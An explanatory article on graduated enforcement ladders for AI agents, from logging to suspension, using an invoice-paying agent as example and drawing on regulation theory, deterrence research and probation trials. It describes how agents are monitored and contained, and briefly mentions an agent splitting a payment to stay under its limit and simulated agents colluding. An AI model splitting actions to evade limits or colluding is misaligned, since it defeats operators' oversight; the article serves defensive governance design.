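# Graduated enforcement ladders for AI agents, from logging to automatic suspension

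## What an enforcement ladder for AI agents consists of

An enforcement ladder is an ordered set of responses to violations by a deployed AI agent, with rules for moving up and down. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or making payments. Each action begins as a tool call, a request from the agent to software outside the model. The operator, meaning the organisation that deploys the agent and sets its permissions, can intervene at that point. The ladder sets out in advance how forcefully to intervene, such as whether to record a suspicious payment and let it go through, refuse it, or switch the agent off. The idea comes from the enforcement pyramid, a scheme for deciding when a regulator should persuade a company and when it should punish one.

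### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices that arrive in a shared mailbox, matches each one to a purchase order and an entry in the supplier register, and instructs the bank to pay. It may pay up to €50,000 without approval. Similar software is already on sale. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes an agent that watches a mailbox for PDF invoices, extracts the data, matches vendors and drafts purchase documents for a person to review. The agent in this example also sends the money, which makes its mistakes harder to undo.

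The mistakes can be ordinary. The agent may pay the same invoice twice, or pay a fraudster who emails new bank details for a real supplier. It may also split a €60,000 invoice into two payments of €30,000, each within the agent's limit.

Its ladder has six rungs:

| Rung | What it does to the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Log | The payment goes through, and the system records that the invoice looked like a duplicate. |
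| Warning | The agent or a clerk receives a message that the supplier's bank details changed yesterday. The payment can still go ahead. |
| Approval hold | The payment waits until a finance manager allows or refuses it. |
| Block | The system refuses the payment, and the agent carries on with other invoices. |
| Restriction | For a week the agent may pay only suppliers it has paid before, and no more than €5,000 at a time. |
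| Suspension | The agent pays nothing until a set time has passed or a person restores it. |

Designers divide the range in different places. The survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that the code editor Cursor offers administrators four settings (allow, warn, require step-up, deny). These correspond roughly to the first four rungs. The survey also found some form of approval hold in 15 production systems, making approval holds among the most widely deployed controls in industry. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a governance framework from the bank Barclays and Columbia University, concentrates on the upper end. It has four levels: closer monitoring, a bar on new plans, withdrawal of tools, and isolation in a simulated environment where tool calls return realistic but inert replies.

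*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes two further responses, rewriting an action before it takes effect and rolling it back afterwards. Both are awkward for payments, so the invoice agent's ladder omits them. Control software that rewrites a payment instruction determines who gets paid, and a refund depends on the recipient's cooperation.

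### Responses to one action and responses to the agent

A warning, an approval hold or a block applies to one payment, while restriction and suspension apply to every payment the agent would make over the coming days, so they require different evidence. To block a payment, the operator needs evidence about that payment, such as an account number that does not match the supplier register, and the agent's general reliability hardly matters. To restrict the agent, the operator needs grounds for expecting more violations. One bad payment is seldom enough, because a reliable agent can miss a good forgery. A mistaken suspension also delays payments to all suppliers, not just one as a mistaken block does.

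Logging belongs to neither group because it doesn't change the payment or the agent's powers. It creates the record that later restrictions are based on.

*RATION* (2026), a design for limiting agents' tool calls, responds differently to different kinds of evidence. If a call breaks an explicit rule, the monitor blocks it and tells the agent which rule it broke. If a call would only push a running total past a behavioural threshold, the monitor holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider. The monitor then raises that threshold to 1.5 times its previous value, so after five interventions it is about 7.6 times its original value. This is a sensible way to avoid repeatedly interrupting a busy agent at the same level of activity, but it is the reverse of an enforcement ladder, where repetition brings a stronger response.

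An agent's earlier actions can also affect whether a single action should be allowed. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that a series of individually innocuous steps can add up to a violation. In the split invoice example, the second payment of €30,000 looks acceptable until it is compared with the first. A system that records the first payment can block the second without judging the agent's character.

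Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, propose requiring more evidence for lasting measures. Their proposal is for autonomous robots, and they have not tested it. A single bad reading is quarantined and lowers the robot's certified standing only if a second reading confirms it or someone rules out measurement error. The exception is an extreme failure, such as no longer being able to recognise people nearby, which shrinks the robot's permitted scope at once.

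### The four parts of a ladder

To build an enforcement ladder, the operator has to specify the rungs, what triggers a response, the rung at which a response starts, and the rules for moving up and down.

*Institutional AI* (2026) contains an unusually explicit example. Two AI agents run competing firms in a simulated market, under a rule against dividing the market between them. A monitoring program searches the public record of prices and quantities for signs of collusion, and a detection triggers enforcement. The ladder runs from Active through Warning and Fined to Suspended. A firm returns to Active when a penalty expires or when it has earned enough credit for good conduct. A published file specifies all of this, and the enforcement program can make only the moves listed there.

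Triggers vary in reliability, and a severe response to an unreliable one does a lot of damage. When real violations are rare, most flags from even a fairly good detector will be false alarms. Eide and Holt propose using mild responses, such as more frequent monitoring, for unreliable triggers and saving severe ones for confirmed evidence. For the invoice agent, an unusual amount might justify a log entry, and a mismatch between the payee's account and the register a hold.

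Enforcement need not start at the lowest rung. The first response to a payment to a company on a sanctions list should be a block, even if the agent has a clean record. Eide and Holt likewise send a robot straight into a safe-stop procedure after a collision, regardless of its other scores.

Rules for moving an agent up the ladder have to state what counts as a repeat violation and over what period. The operator might decide that three blocked payments in 30 days lead to a restriction. But a simple count penalises high-volume agents, because an agent that pays 2,000 invoices a month can collect more flags than one that pays 50, even with a lower error rate. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026), a protocol for AI agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base, weights violations by severity and uses a window in which sporadic errors alone are unlikely to cause escalation.

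The designs disagree about how an agent should move back down the ladder. *Institutional AI* lets some penalties expire with time. Eide and Holt let the system narrow a robot's authority automatically but require a person to confirm any widening, on the grounds that excessive caution is easier to repair than excessive trust. Their rule looks better for the invoice agent. Letting a penalty expire doesn't change the agent, so the same model with the same instructions will probably handle the same forged email the same way next week. Eide and Holt add that the steps for restoring authority should be specified as clearly as the steps for restricting it, because operators who expect a suspension to be permanent have a reason to hide violations.

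*Institutional AI* recommends using the fewest enforcement states that will deter violations and allow recovery, because every extra state or parameter makes the rules harder to understand and easier to exploit. Six rungs is fairly many by that standard, and an operator who cannot say when a warning should escalate to a hold would do better to drop one of the two.

### How a ladder differs from a risk tier and a circuit breaker

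A risk tier is a classification that the operator makes before deployment, based on what the agent can do or access. Wang and colleagues determine the tier from an index of twelve capabilities, four each under autonomy, adaptability and continuity (how much the agent carries over from one session to the next). They score each capability from 0 to 3 and divide the total by 36. If the invoice agent scores 5 for autonomy, 2 for adaptability and 4 for continuity, its index is 11/36, or about 0.31, which falls in the second of four tiers. The index doesn't take into account the agent's past errors, such as paying the wrong supplier.

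Singapore's government also recommends controls of this kind. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement by its digital ministry (MDDI), advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and access to tools at the outset, and to define checkpoints that require human approval.

A ladder responds to an agent's conduct after deployment. The agent's tier can help set the starting rung. Wang and colleagues, for example, apply stronger containment to higher-tier agents for the same violation. Tiering and enforcement can overlap, however. In one of their illustrations, a customer-support agent starts rewriting refund policies during live chats, and the system immediately recalculates the agent's index.

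A circuit breaker responds to conduct, but in its basic form it has one threshold and one response. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage Kubernetes (software for running applications across many servers), includes a breaker and tiers. The tiers let an agent read live systems freely but require approval or review before it changes them. The breaker opens when the agent repeatedly fails to fix the same fault, when it is repeatedly refused, or when a change does not improve the problem that prompted it. In each case, a person takes over the incident. The breaker is mainly meant to stop runaway loops, which the paper describes as the most likely harm in practice because they require no attacker.

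A breaker on the invoice agent might stop all payments after five refusals in an hour. It would be quick to build and easy to understand. But it would treat five typing errors in invoice numbers the same as five attempted payments to a fraudster, and it would not respond to four refusals of either kind.

### Where enforcement sits

How much good a response does can depend on when it arrives. Besanson (2026) distinguishes four enforcement points in *SARC*, an architecture for governing agents while they run.

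The Pre-Action Gate checks a tool call before it is sent. It suits rules that need only the current state and the proposed action, such as a payment limit or a requirement that the supplier be verified. The Action-Time Monitor watches a call in progress and can interrupt it. There is little to monitor in a single bank transfer, but the monitor might have time to stop an upload of 300 payments halfway. The Post-Action Auditor compares the state before and after an action, so it can prevent the next payment but not the one that has just gone out.

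The Escalation Router sends flagged actions to a person and returns that person's ruling to the agent. It isn't tied to one point in the cycle, and any of the other three can pass it an action. In Besanson's sample specification, orders of €50,000 or more go to procurement managers, and an order is refused if they don't answer within ten minutes. A router needs rules for which actions to send. Kaptein and colleagues describe human approval as an action that a governance mechanism can invoke, not a governance mechanism by itself.

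Blocks and approval holds therefore belong at the gate. The evidence for a restriction or a suspension will often come from the auditor, but the response takes effect at the gate, as a tighter rule for the next call. Tallam divides the cycle more finely, into seven points from forming a plan to sealing the audit record. The most important one here is "action commit", the last point at which anyone can stop an action without compensating for it afterwards. For the invoice agent, that is just before the instruction reaches the bank.

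Besanson compared several arrangements in a simulation of a purchasing agent rewarded for the total amount it spent. Each of 50 runs contained 1,000 orders, and any order above €50,000 needed approval. With checks only after the fact, an average of 26.8 such orders per run went through without approval. With the approval gate in place, none did. Both results are unsurprising because the simulation draws order sizes from a distribution in which about 27 in 1,000 exceed €50,000, the later audit stopped none of them, and the gate could read every amount without error.

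The runs with a faulty gate are more informative. When the check missed 10% of violations and enforcement failed 5% of the time, an average of 3.66 unapproved orders got through. That is far fewer than 26.8, and close to the roughly 4 expected from adding the two error rates (15% of 26.8).

The simulation also included a rule to be applied after the action, which required the agent to slow down once spending over 24 hours reached €475,000. A system that enforced only the approval and supplier-review rules, which both apply before the action, had about 937 breaches of the spending threshold per run. Adding an auditor that slowed later orders cut this to about 99. Besanson notes that any system with the same slowing rule should do about as well. This setup sent about 160 of every 1,000 orders to a person, which comes to 16 hours of work at the assumed six minutes each.

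### What a response is for

A response to a violation can serve three purposes. It deters if the agent, or someone responsible for it, avoids violations to avoid the penalty. It corrects if it removes the cause, for example when the agent changes its plan after learning which rule it broke, or when the operator fixes a faulty instruction. It incapacitates if it removes the agent's ability to commit the violation, whatever the agent is trying to do.

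The choice of rung depends on which of deterrence, correction and incapacitation will work. A warning relies entirely on the first two. If the agent keeps no memory from one invoice to the next and no clerk reads the messages, a warning accomplishes nothing, and the operator should start at a hold or a block. Blocks and suspensions work by incapacitation, which doesn't need the agent's cooperation. A block stops the agent from making one payment, and a suspension stops it from making any.

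Johnson makes much the same distinction: sanctions can deter agents that remember them and operators who pay attention, but only contain the rest. Johnson's protocol also provides correction, by quarantining malfunctioning agents for a limited time so that they can be repaired. Johnson's simulation never tested the sanctions, so only argument supports this part of the protocol. Experimental evidence gives some reason to doubt deterrence. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) found that sanctions in a simulated town left the punished agent's behaviour unchanged, whereas refusing harmful actions in advance prevented them.

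The purposes also explain why the invoice agent's ladder contains no fine, although the one in *Institutional AI* does. A fine works mainly by deterrence, and the simulated firms had profits to lose, whereas the invoice agent owns nothing. If it pays invoices twice because of a fault in the matching software, the useful response is to notify whoever can fix it. If the agent keeps accepting forged bank details, the operator should hold every payment to a recently changed account until someone has telephoned the supplier.

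## Responsive regulation: why regulators start with persuasion

Enforcement ladders come from the regulation of companies, where inspectors and scholars long disagreed about whether firms comply with the law only when they face tough sanctions or whether gentle persuasion usually works. Responsive regulation is a theory of when to use each approach. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) advise regulators to begin with persuasion, escalate if the firm doesn't respond, and relent once it does.

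### The enforcement pyramid

The example pyramid has six levels. An inspector who finds a breach in a nursing home starts by explaining the rule and asking the manager to comply. If that fails, the agency sends a warning letter. After that it can impose a civil fine, then bring a criminal prosecution, then suspend the home's licence, and finally revoke it. The scheme is a pyramid because the width of each level represents the share of enforcement activity there, and most cases should end at the base.

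Regulators use persuasion to appeal to a firm's sense of responsibility, and fines and prosecutions to appeal to its self-interest. If neither approach changes the firm's behavior, they can revoke its license so that it can no longer operate.

An agency whose only power is to withdraw a licence can rarely use it. Taking a television station off the air, for example, is politically impossible for all but the most extraordinary offences, and the station knows it. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine a law that covers five offences of rising seriousness but provides only two sanctions, suited to the third and fourth. The two mildest offences go unpunished because either sanction would be excessive, and the gravest is punished less than the public thinks it deserves. More levels of sanction fill those gaps. They also discourage stalling, since a firm that can always negotiate a later deadline gains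 by holding out unless the penalty rises in the meantime.

A second pyramid applies to whole industries. It starts with self-regulation, then moves to rules that firms write and the state ratifies and enforces, then to detailed state regulation with discretionary punishment, and finally to detailed state regulation with automatic punishment.

### The regulation game

*Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) gives a reason to start softly that doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill. It models enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma between a regulator and a firm. In each round, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate.

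Scholz's illustration draws on two Californian air pollution cases. In one, a firm changed its production process and cut emissions more, and at lower cost, than the legally required scrubber (a device that cleans exhaust gases) would have. In the other, a firm fought the agency for years and then installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed. Scholz put rough annual figures on these two outcomes and invented the other two.

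| | Agency enforces flexibly | Agency enforces strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons of pollution removed; firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed; firm pays $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons removed; firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed; firm pays $3 million |

In a single encounter, the firm saves $1 million by evading, whatever the agency does, and the agency removes another 25 tons by being strict, whatever the firm does. So the firm evades, the agency is strict, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

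Repetition can change this if the agency plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the firm's previous move. Let *w* be the weight that the firm gives to a dollar of next year's costs, compared with a dollar of this year's. Against a tit-for-tat agency, the firm's total costs in millions of dollars are:

- 2 / (1 − *w*) if it always complies
- 1 + 3*w* / (1 − *w*) if it always evades
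- (1 + 4*w*) / (1 − *w*²) if it alternates, starting with evasion

The three totals are equal when *w* is 0.5, and above that point steady compliance is cheapest. Scholz takes 0.8 as a plausible figure for an ordinary industrial company. Compliance then costs $10 million, alternation about $11.7 million and evasion $13 million. A firm that has already evaded must endure one year of strict enforcement before the agency relents, but when *w* is above 0.5, reforming still costs less than continuing to evade. Forgiveness matters because a firm facing permanent strict enforcement would have no reason to reform.

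But *w* also includes the chance of another encounter. If the same company thought it had only an even chance of meeting the inspector again, *w* would fall to 0.4. Evasion would then cost $3 million and compliance about $3.3 million, so the company would cheat.

### Five premises

The game covers firms that care only about money. Ayres and Braithwaite want a rule that also suits firms that care about other things, and their argument needs five premises:

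1. Firms have different motives, and the regulator doesn't know them in advance.
2. Persuasion is cheaper than punishment, and it works on the willing.
3. Punishing first destroys goodwill.
4. A credible severe sanction makes the lower levels work.
5. The firm remembers how the regulator treated it, and it can change.

### Motives and costs

The evidence on motives comes largely from Braithwaite's fieldwork with companies and their inspectors. Some nursing homes gave the best care they could afford. Others met a low minimum and then maximised profit, yet two of those kept residents who could no longer pay, at a substantial loss. Ayres and Braithwaite also cite Chester Bowles, who worked in America's wartime price-control office. Bowles thought 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey if the threat to punish the dishonest 5% was credible. These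 figures are an administrator's impression rather than a count, but people still quote them because they explain why an agency might need to punish a few firms to persuade the rest.

One objection to trying persuasion first is that inspectors often already know which firms are uncooperative. Scholz notes that British factory inspectors routinely sorted firms into cooperative and uncooperative ones. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that the same firm can look unscrupulous one month and responsible the next, sometimes because the inspector is dealing with a different manager, and that wrongly writing a firm off has serious consequences. This is a good reply for a firm with a short or mixed record, but a weaker one for a firm that has exploited leniency several times.

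Persuasion is easier to justify on grounds of cost. In a hypothetical example from Scholz, cooperative enforcement costs $300 per firm and strict enforcement costs $1,000. Strict enforcement produces an extra $800 of social benefit from an evasive firm, but only $600 from a more compliant one, because there is less to find. The extra $700 is therefore worth spending only on the evasive firm.

Ayres and Braithwaite concede that persuasion fails against a profit-minded firm that the regulator will meet only once, such as a foreign trader passing through customs. But they argue that the state can't afford to prosecute every such case either, so for minor offences it may still do better to ask for voluntary correction and get it from those who are willing.

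### Whether punishment destroys goodwill

People who see themselves as responsible resent being treated as cheats. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of a taxpayer who has honestly misread a rule. He apologises and pays if the auditor assumes he made a mistake, but fights if the auditor threatens him. They support this with psychological research, including a review of more than 50 studies in which rewards, deadlines and surveillance tended to weaken people's later motivation. Much of this research involved children and college students, though, and a company with a legal department may react differently.

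A survey of companies gives more direct evidence, but it only partly supports the theory. In *The Fels Effect*, Parker and Nielsen (2011) asked 2,321 of Australia's largest businesses about the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces competition and consumer law, and 999 replied between mid-2004 and mid-2005. Firms that thought enforcement was more likely and more severe reported a *stronger* duty to obey the law. The standardised coefficient was 0.15 (0 means no association) after controls for size, resources, management planning and past contact with the regulator. Firms that found the ACCC accommodating reported slightly more compliance work (0.08) but also slightly more resistance to the regulator (0.09).

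A defender can fairly reply that the survey measured only fear of a strong regulator, not the effect of being penalized for a first mistake. The finding still counts against the cruder view that threats by themselves turn firms against the law.

### Severe sanctions

The most distinctive claim in *Responsive Regulation* is that a more severe sanction at the top of the enforcement ladder produces more cooperation at the bottom. A firm can ignore a warning letter if no severe sanction can follow it, but it has reason to cooperate if the agency can eventually close the business and the firm believes that it would.

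Ayres and Braithwaite call a regulator with enormous powers that it hardly ever uses a "benign big gun". The phrase comes from a study of 96 Australian agencies, which identified a group of such regulators. The Reserve Bank, for instance, could take over banks, and the Broadcasting Tribunal could revoke licences. The data could not establish whether these agencies achieved more than others, so the pattern suggested the theory but did not test it. The same pattern would appear if powerful industries had pressured their regulators into not using their powers.

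Reputation may matter more than legal power. British water-pollution inspectors, whose courts imposed derisory fines, talked up the humiliation of a court appearance and behaved as if prosecution were inevitable. A bluff of this sort lasts until a litigious firm calls it. Ayres and Braithwaite also warn against keeping threats in the foreground. They criticise the American workplace-safety agency OSHA for constantly imposing small fines with nothing serious behind them, which annoyed firms without deterring them. (How large and how certain a penalty must be is a question for deterrence theory.)

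Braithwaite has since narrowed the claim. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* cites findings by Erica Chenoweth and colleagues that nonviolent resistance to a regime is twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle, and that adding a violent wing makes a nonviolent movement less effective. A more forceful last resort does harm in that setting, so the "big gun" can't be a general theory of how to influence people. A licensing authority is very different from a civil uprising, but the warning applies to any sanction that its targets regard as illegitimate.

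### The compliance trap

That problem arises in ordinary business regulation too. Parker's *The “Compliance” Trap* (2006) examined the ACCC's campaign against cartels, in which competitors agree to fix prices or divide up customers. She studied four cases that her interviewees considered successes, and also interviewed 37 agency staff and 21 specialist lawyers about the agency's enforcement in general.

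The fines were too small to deter offending. Estimated profits were more than twice the penalties in a cartel of transformer makers, and more than 50 times the penalties in a fire-protection cartel. So the ACCC tried to deter firms in other ways as well. It publicised its cases, pursued individual executives as well as companies, and insisted on admissions of liability, and firms mostly settled.

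They also complained bitterly, because many did not accept that they had done anything shameful. The managing director of one transformer company said he had knowingly broken the law to keep his factories open and save jobs. The freight company TNT agreed to pay A$6 million, then announced it had settled for commercial reasons and accepted no guilt.

Parker argues that regulators face a "compliance trap" when politicians and the public don't regard an offence as serious. If the regulator condemns the offence, it looks unfair, and big firms lobby to weaken the regulator. If it stops condemning the offence, it has to fall back on fines that firms can treat as a business expense. Whatever enforcement technique it uses, it can escape the trap only with political support. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) similarly hypothesises that tit-for-tat succeeds where regulators can bring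 the law and people's morality into line.

The interviews clearly show that executives resented the ACCC, but not how much that resentment reduced compliance. Executives who have just paid a fine are also not neutral judges. Parker and Nielsen found that large businesses generally viewed the ACCC more favourably than the public criticism suggests.

### Memory and the capacity to change

Escalation depends on the firm connecting a penalty with its past conduct and being able to act on the lesson. Most companies have files, lawyers and managers for this purpose. But some inspectors told Braithwaite's team that certain nursing-home owners resented instructions so much that they let the state shut their facilities. Other firms break rules because they are incompetent, and a larger fine won't teach them how to comply.

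Under the pyramid, the regulator can offer the incompetent firm expert advice and stop the defiant one by taking its licence. The scheme can therefore still work when the premise fails for a particular firm, provided the regulator notices and doesn't keep raising fines. If the premise failed for most regulated firms, the middle of the pyramid would have little point. Experiments are needed to find out whether it holds for AI agents.

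### Tests of the theory

In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) used the Australian survey to test the theory as a whole. They asked how firms perceived the regulator's reactions and their own counter-reactions during investigation and enforcement. They separated tit-for-tat from a "restorative justice" version of responsiveness, which puts more weight on dialogue and repair.

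The regulator hardly ever used tit-for-tat. When it did, there was a little evidence that firms' behaviour improved and none that their attitudes did. The restorative version had clearer effects on attitudes but none on behaviour. These results modestly support the theory, which holds that both should improve, but the strategy is hard to test when the regulator so rarely uses it.

The 2011 analysis compared firms by their overall impression of the ACCC. It sorted 898 of them into three groups:

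| How the firm saw the ACCC | Share of firms | Compliance work | Felt duty to obey | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening | 46% | baseline | baseline | baseline |
| Fair but unthreatening | 35% | −0.16 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Both strong and fair | 19% | no clear difference | +0.16 | −0.22 |

The figures are standardised coefficients after controls. "Compliance work" means the practical steps that managers reported taking to keep within the law. Firms that saw the ACCC as gentle did less of this work than firms that saw it as threatening. Firms that saw it as both strong and fair did as much as those that saw it as threatening, and had better attitudes.

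Responsive regulation predicts this pattern, but the pattern is weak evidence that responsive enforcement causes compliance. Firms described their own conduct at a single point in time, and a law-abiding firm may think well of the regulator because it has had little trouble from it. A firm's own resources mattered more for compliance work (0.37) than its view of the ACCC did. Parker and Nielsen also say that organisational factors are probably more important than opinions of the regulator.

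### When to start higher up

In *Really responsive regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2008) object that the pyramid makes regulators focus too much on whether a firm is cooperating. They argue that a regulator should also consider how the firm understands its business, what the regulator's own institutions allow, how its different tools interact, whether its approach is working, and how all of these change. Climbing one level at a time can be the wrong response even to an uncooperative firm, and there may be no time for it when the risk is potentially catastrophic. Coming back down can also be difficult, because a prosecution damages the relationship that persuasion depends on.

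The point about catastrophe is compatible with Braithwaite's view. *Responsive regulation*, a summary on his website, describes starting low as a *presumption*, which leaves room for exceptions. *Responsive Regulation* also warns against choosing "a fly swatter to stop a charging bull". An inspector who finds a gas leak in an occupied building should clear the building, even if the owner is cooperative.

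This exception makes the theory more sensible but harder to apply. Either someone decides beforehand which dangers are serious enough to qualify, or the inspector has to decide on the spot, under pressure from the firm.

### British law and regulators that stay at the bottom

Two official reviews brought these ideas into British law. Philip Hampton's 2005 review recommended fewer inspections of low-risk businesses, more advice, and quicker, tougher penalties for the few that persistently break the rules. Richard Macrory's 2006 review found that regulators relied too heavily on criminal prosecution and had too few options between warnings and the courts, the gap that Ayres and Braithwaite had described. The Regulatory Enforcement and Sanctions Act 2008 allowed ministers to give regulators intermediate powers, including fines without prosecution, stop notices, and undertakings, in which a firm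 makes a binding promise to put things right.

Regulators may not use all the enforcement levels they have. The criminologists Steve Tombs and David Whyte accuse British regulators of staying at the bottom of the pyramid. In workplace safety, they say, inspections and prosecutions declined while the language of responsive and risk-based enforcement made the decline look like good practice.

Braithwaite can fairly reply that a regulator that never escalates isn't following his theory, since persuasion is supposed to work because the regulator can escalate. But this doesn't explain why regulators would escalate, and the theory gives reason to expect they won't. Cooperation develops when the same inspectors deal repeatedly with the same few firms. In the study of 96 Australian agencies, prosecution was less common under these conditions. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that an industry can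 also capture its regulator under the same conditions.

Their remedy is to add a third party, such as a trade union or an environmental group, with access to everything the regulator knows, a seat in the negotiations, and the same right to prosecute. In a unionised factory, elected safety representatives would accompany the inspector and receive the report. If the inspector failed to act on a dangerous machine, the representatives could take the case to court. Braithwaite now puts this at the centre of the theory, arguing that without a third party money will corrupt the regulator. This answers Tombs and Whyte better than the pyramid alone, because it gives the power to escalate to people who work beside the machine.

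## Deterrence: the certainty, size and speed of a penalty

Responsive regulation needs a penalty that firms fear, but the theory doesn't specify how large the penalty must be or how often it must follow a violation. Economists had already proposed a way to calculate both. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to benefit more from it than from any other use of their time and money.

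### Becker's condition

Let *G* be the gain from a violation, *p* the probability of a penalty and *F* the size of the penalty. Someone who cares only about the average result will comply if

*p* × *F* > *G*

Suppose a factory saves €10,000 a year by dumping its waste instead of treating it. If inspectors visit one factory in ten each year and always recognise dumping, the fine has to exceed €100,000 to deter it. If they visit half the factories, a fine just over €20,000 is enough. Doubling the fine has the same effect on *p* × *F* as doubling the number of visits, so certainty and size are interchangeable in the formula.

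They don't cost the same, though. Suppose there are 1,000 such factories and each visit costs €500:

| Share of factories visited | Yearly cost of visits | Fine must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | €250,000 | €20,000 |
| 10% | €50,000 | €100,000 |
| 1% | €5,000 | €1,000,000 |

The policy in the last row deters as much as the one in the first, at a fiftieth of the cost. Becker concludes that if offenders respond only to *p* × *F*, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those very heavily. He thinks this saving may explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh sentences with a low chance of conviction. But he acknowledges that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is extreme. The fine in the last row also wouldn't deter a factory worth €200,000, because it couldn't pay €1 million.

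Certainty and size are also interchangeable only for people who are indifferent to risk. People who enjoy a gamble would rather face a 1% chance of losing €1 million than an even chance of losing €20,000, although the average loss is the same. More inspections therefore deter them better than bigger fines do. Becker knew that people with judicial experience generally thought certainty mattered more than severity, and he inferred that offenders tend to like risk. That inference fits the theory to their experience, but certainty might matter more for simpler reasons.

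### Certainty and severity in practice

In *Deterrence*, Nagin reviews the research and concludes that the risk of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment.

Longer prison sentences have a poor record of deterring crime. Project Exile in Richmond, Virginia, sent people with felony records who committed gun crimes to the federal courts, which imposed much longer terms, but it had no apparent deterrent effect. Penalties also rise sharply when a young offender legally becomes an adult, yet a careful study of Florida crime records found no clear drop in offending at 18. California's "three strikes" law, which threatened at least 25 years in prison for a third serious felony, did better. People with two strikes had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people whose second trial had ended in conviction for a lesser offence. Even so, the cost of those prison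 terms probably far exceeded the benefit.

More policing has a better record of reducing crime. During terrorism alerts in Washington, D.C., police presence around the National Mall rose by perhaps half, and crime fell. In Minneapolis, researchers randomly assigned some high-crime locations to receive about twice the usual patrols, and calls to the police about crime fell by 6% to 13%. When German soldiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in 1944, street robbery rose sharply. Fraud, which visible patrols do less to deter, changed less.

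Nagin attributes this to the diminishing returns of severity. A few days in jail are much worse than none, but five more years add little to the threat of a 20-year sentence. In one randomised trial, the threat of a short spell in jail persuaded people to pay overdue court fines, an effect the researchers called "the miracle of the cells". Arrest also has consequences of its own, such as the loss of a job or of a family's respect, whatever a court decides later.

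Becker's *p* combines several probabilities, but the evidence covers only the chance of being caught. Suppose police catch 20% of burglars, prosecutors charge half of those, courts convict 80% of the people charged, and judges jail half of the people convicted. Then 4% of burglars go to jail. Catching 40% of burglars would double that figure, and so would jailing everyone convicted. The two changes are equivalent in the formula, but the research supports only the first. Nagin warns that it doesn't support mandatory prison terms. For an enforcement ladder, this is a reason to spend money on detection, but it doesn't establish that every detected violation must automatically lead to a penalty.

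Detection is also where AI agents differ most from burglars. An operator can check every tool call automatically, so checking only 1% of payments saves little. The hard part is recognising which calls are violations.

There is less research on speed. Tyler (2024) ranks speed second, behind likelihood and ahead of size. Nagin points out that the theory is ambiguous, because a person is always better off postponing a fine but might reasonably want to get a jail term over with.

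### Hawaii's experiment with short, certain penalties

The best-known attempt to put certainty and speed ahead of severity is HOPE (Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement). People on probation live in the community under conditions such as staying off drugs. *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009) reports that in ordinary probation, officers often detected few violations and punished few of those, but a punishment could mean months or years in prison.

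HOPE began with a judge warning probationers that every violation would lead to a short stay in jail. Each morning, probationers phoned a hotline, and those whose assigned colour had come up had to take a drug test by 2 p.m. Under the old system, they might have had a month's notice. Officers immediately arrested anyone who failed a test, and a judge usually heard the case within 72 hours. The typical penalty was a few days in jail, with longer stays for further violations.

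Researchers tested the programme on 493 people at high risk of violating probation, randomly assigning two-thirds to HOPE. The National Institute of Justice's *"Swift and Certain" Sanctions in Probation Are Highly Effective* (2012) reports that after a year, the HOPE group was 55% less likely than the rest to have been arrested for a new crime, 72% less likely to use drugs and 53% less likely to have had their probation revoked. Judges at first imposed jail terms of different lengths, and the longer ones worked no better.

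Hawken and Kleiman also describe how widespread violations weaken enforcement. When many people break the rules, officers and courts can't respond to every violation, so each one is less likely to be punished and more people break the rules. HOPE avoided this by starting with 35 people and taking four years to reach 1,500. An operator that introduced approval holds for hundreds of agents on the same day could similarly overwhelm its reviewers.

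The effects were smaller in the long run. *HOPE II* (Hawken, Kulick and colleagues, 2016) followed the people in the trial for 76 months. The gap in new criminal charges had shrunk to 42% for people in the programme against 47% for the comparison group, a difference that could have been chance. Revocations (sending someone to prison for violating probation) were still far lower in the programme, at 13% against 27%. Probationers also thought punishment was more likely than it was. Deterrence depends on the risk people perceive, so the programme benefited from its reputation.

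### The replication

The next trial was three times as large. Lattimore, Dawes and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation with Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment*, randomly assigned 1,504 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas to either HOPE (743 people) or ordinary probation (761).

| Outcome | HOPE | Ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 40% | 44% |
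| Revocation | 25% | 22% |
| New arrest or revocation | 49% | 50% |
| New conviction | 28% | 26% |

Overall, HOPE did not reduce reoffending. It put people in jail more often and for more days in total, sent three times as many to residential treatment, and generally cost more. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of programme ratings, now lists this version of HOPE as "Ineffective".

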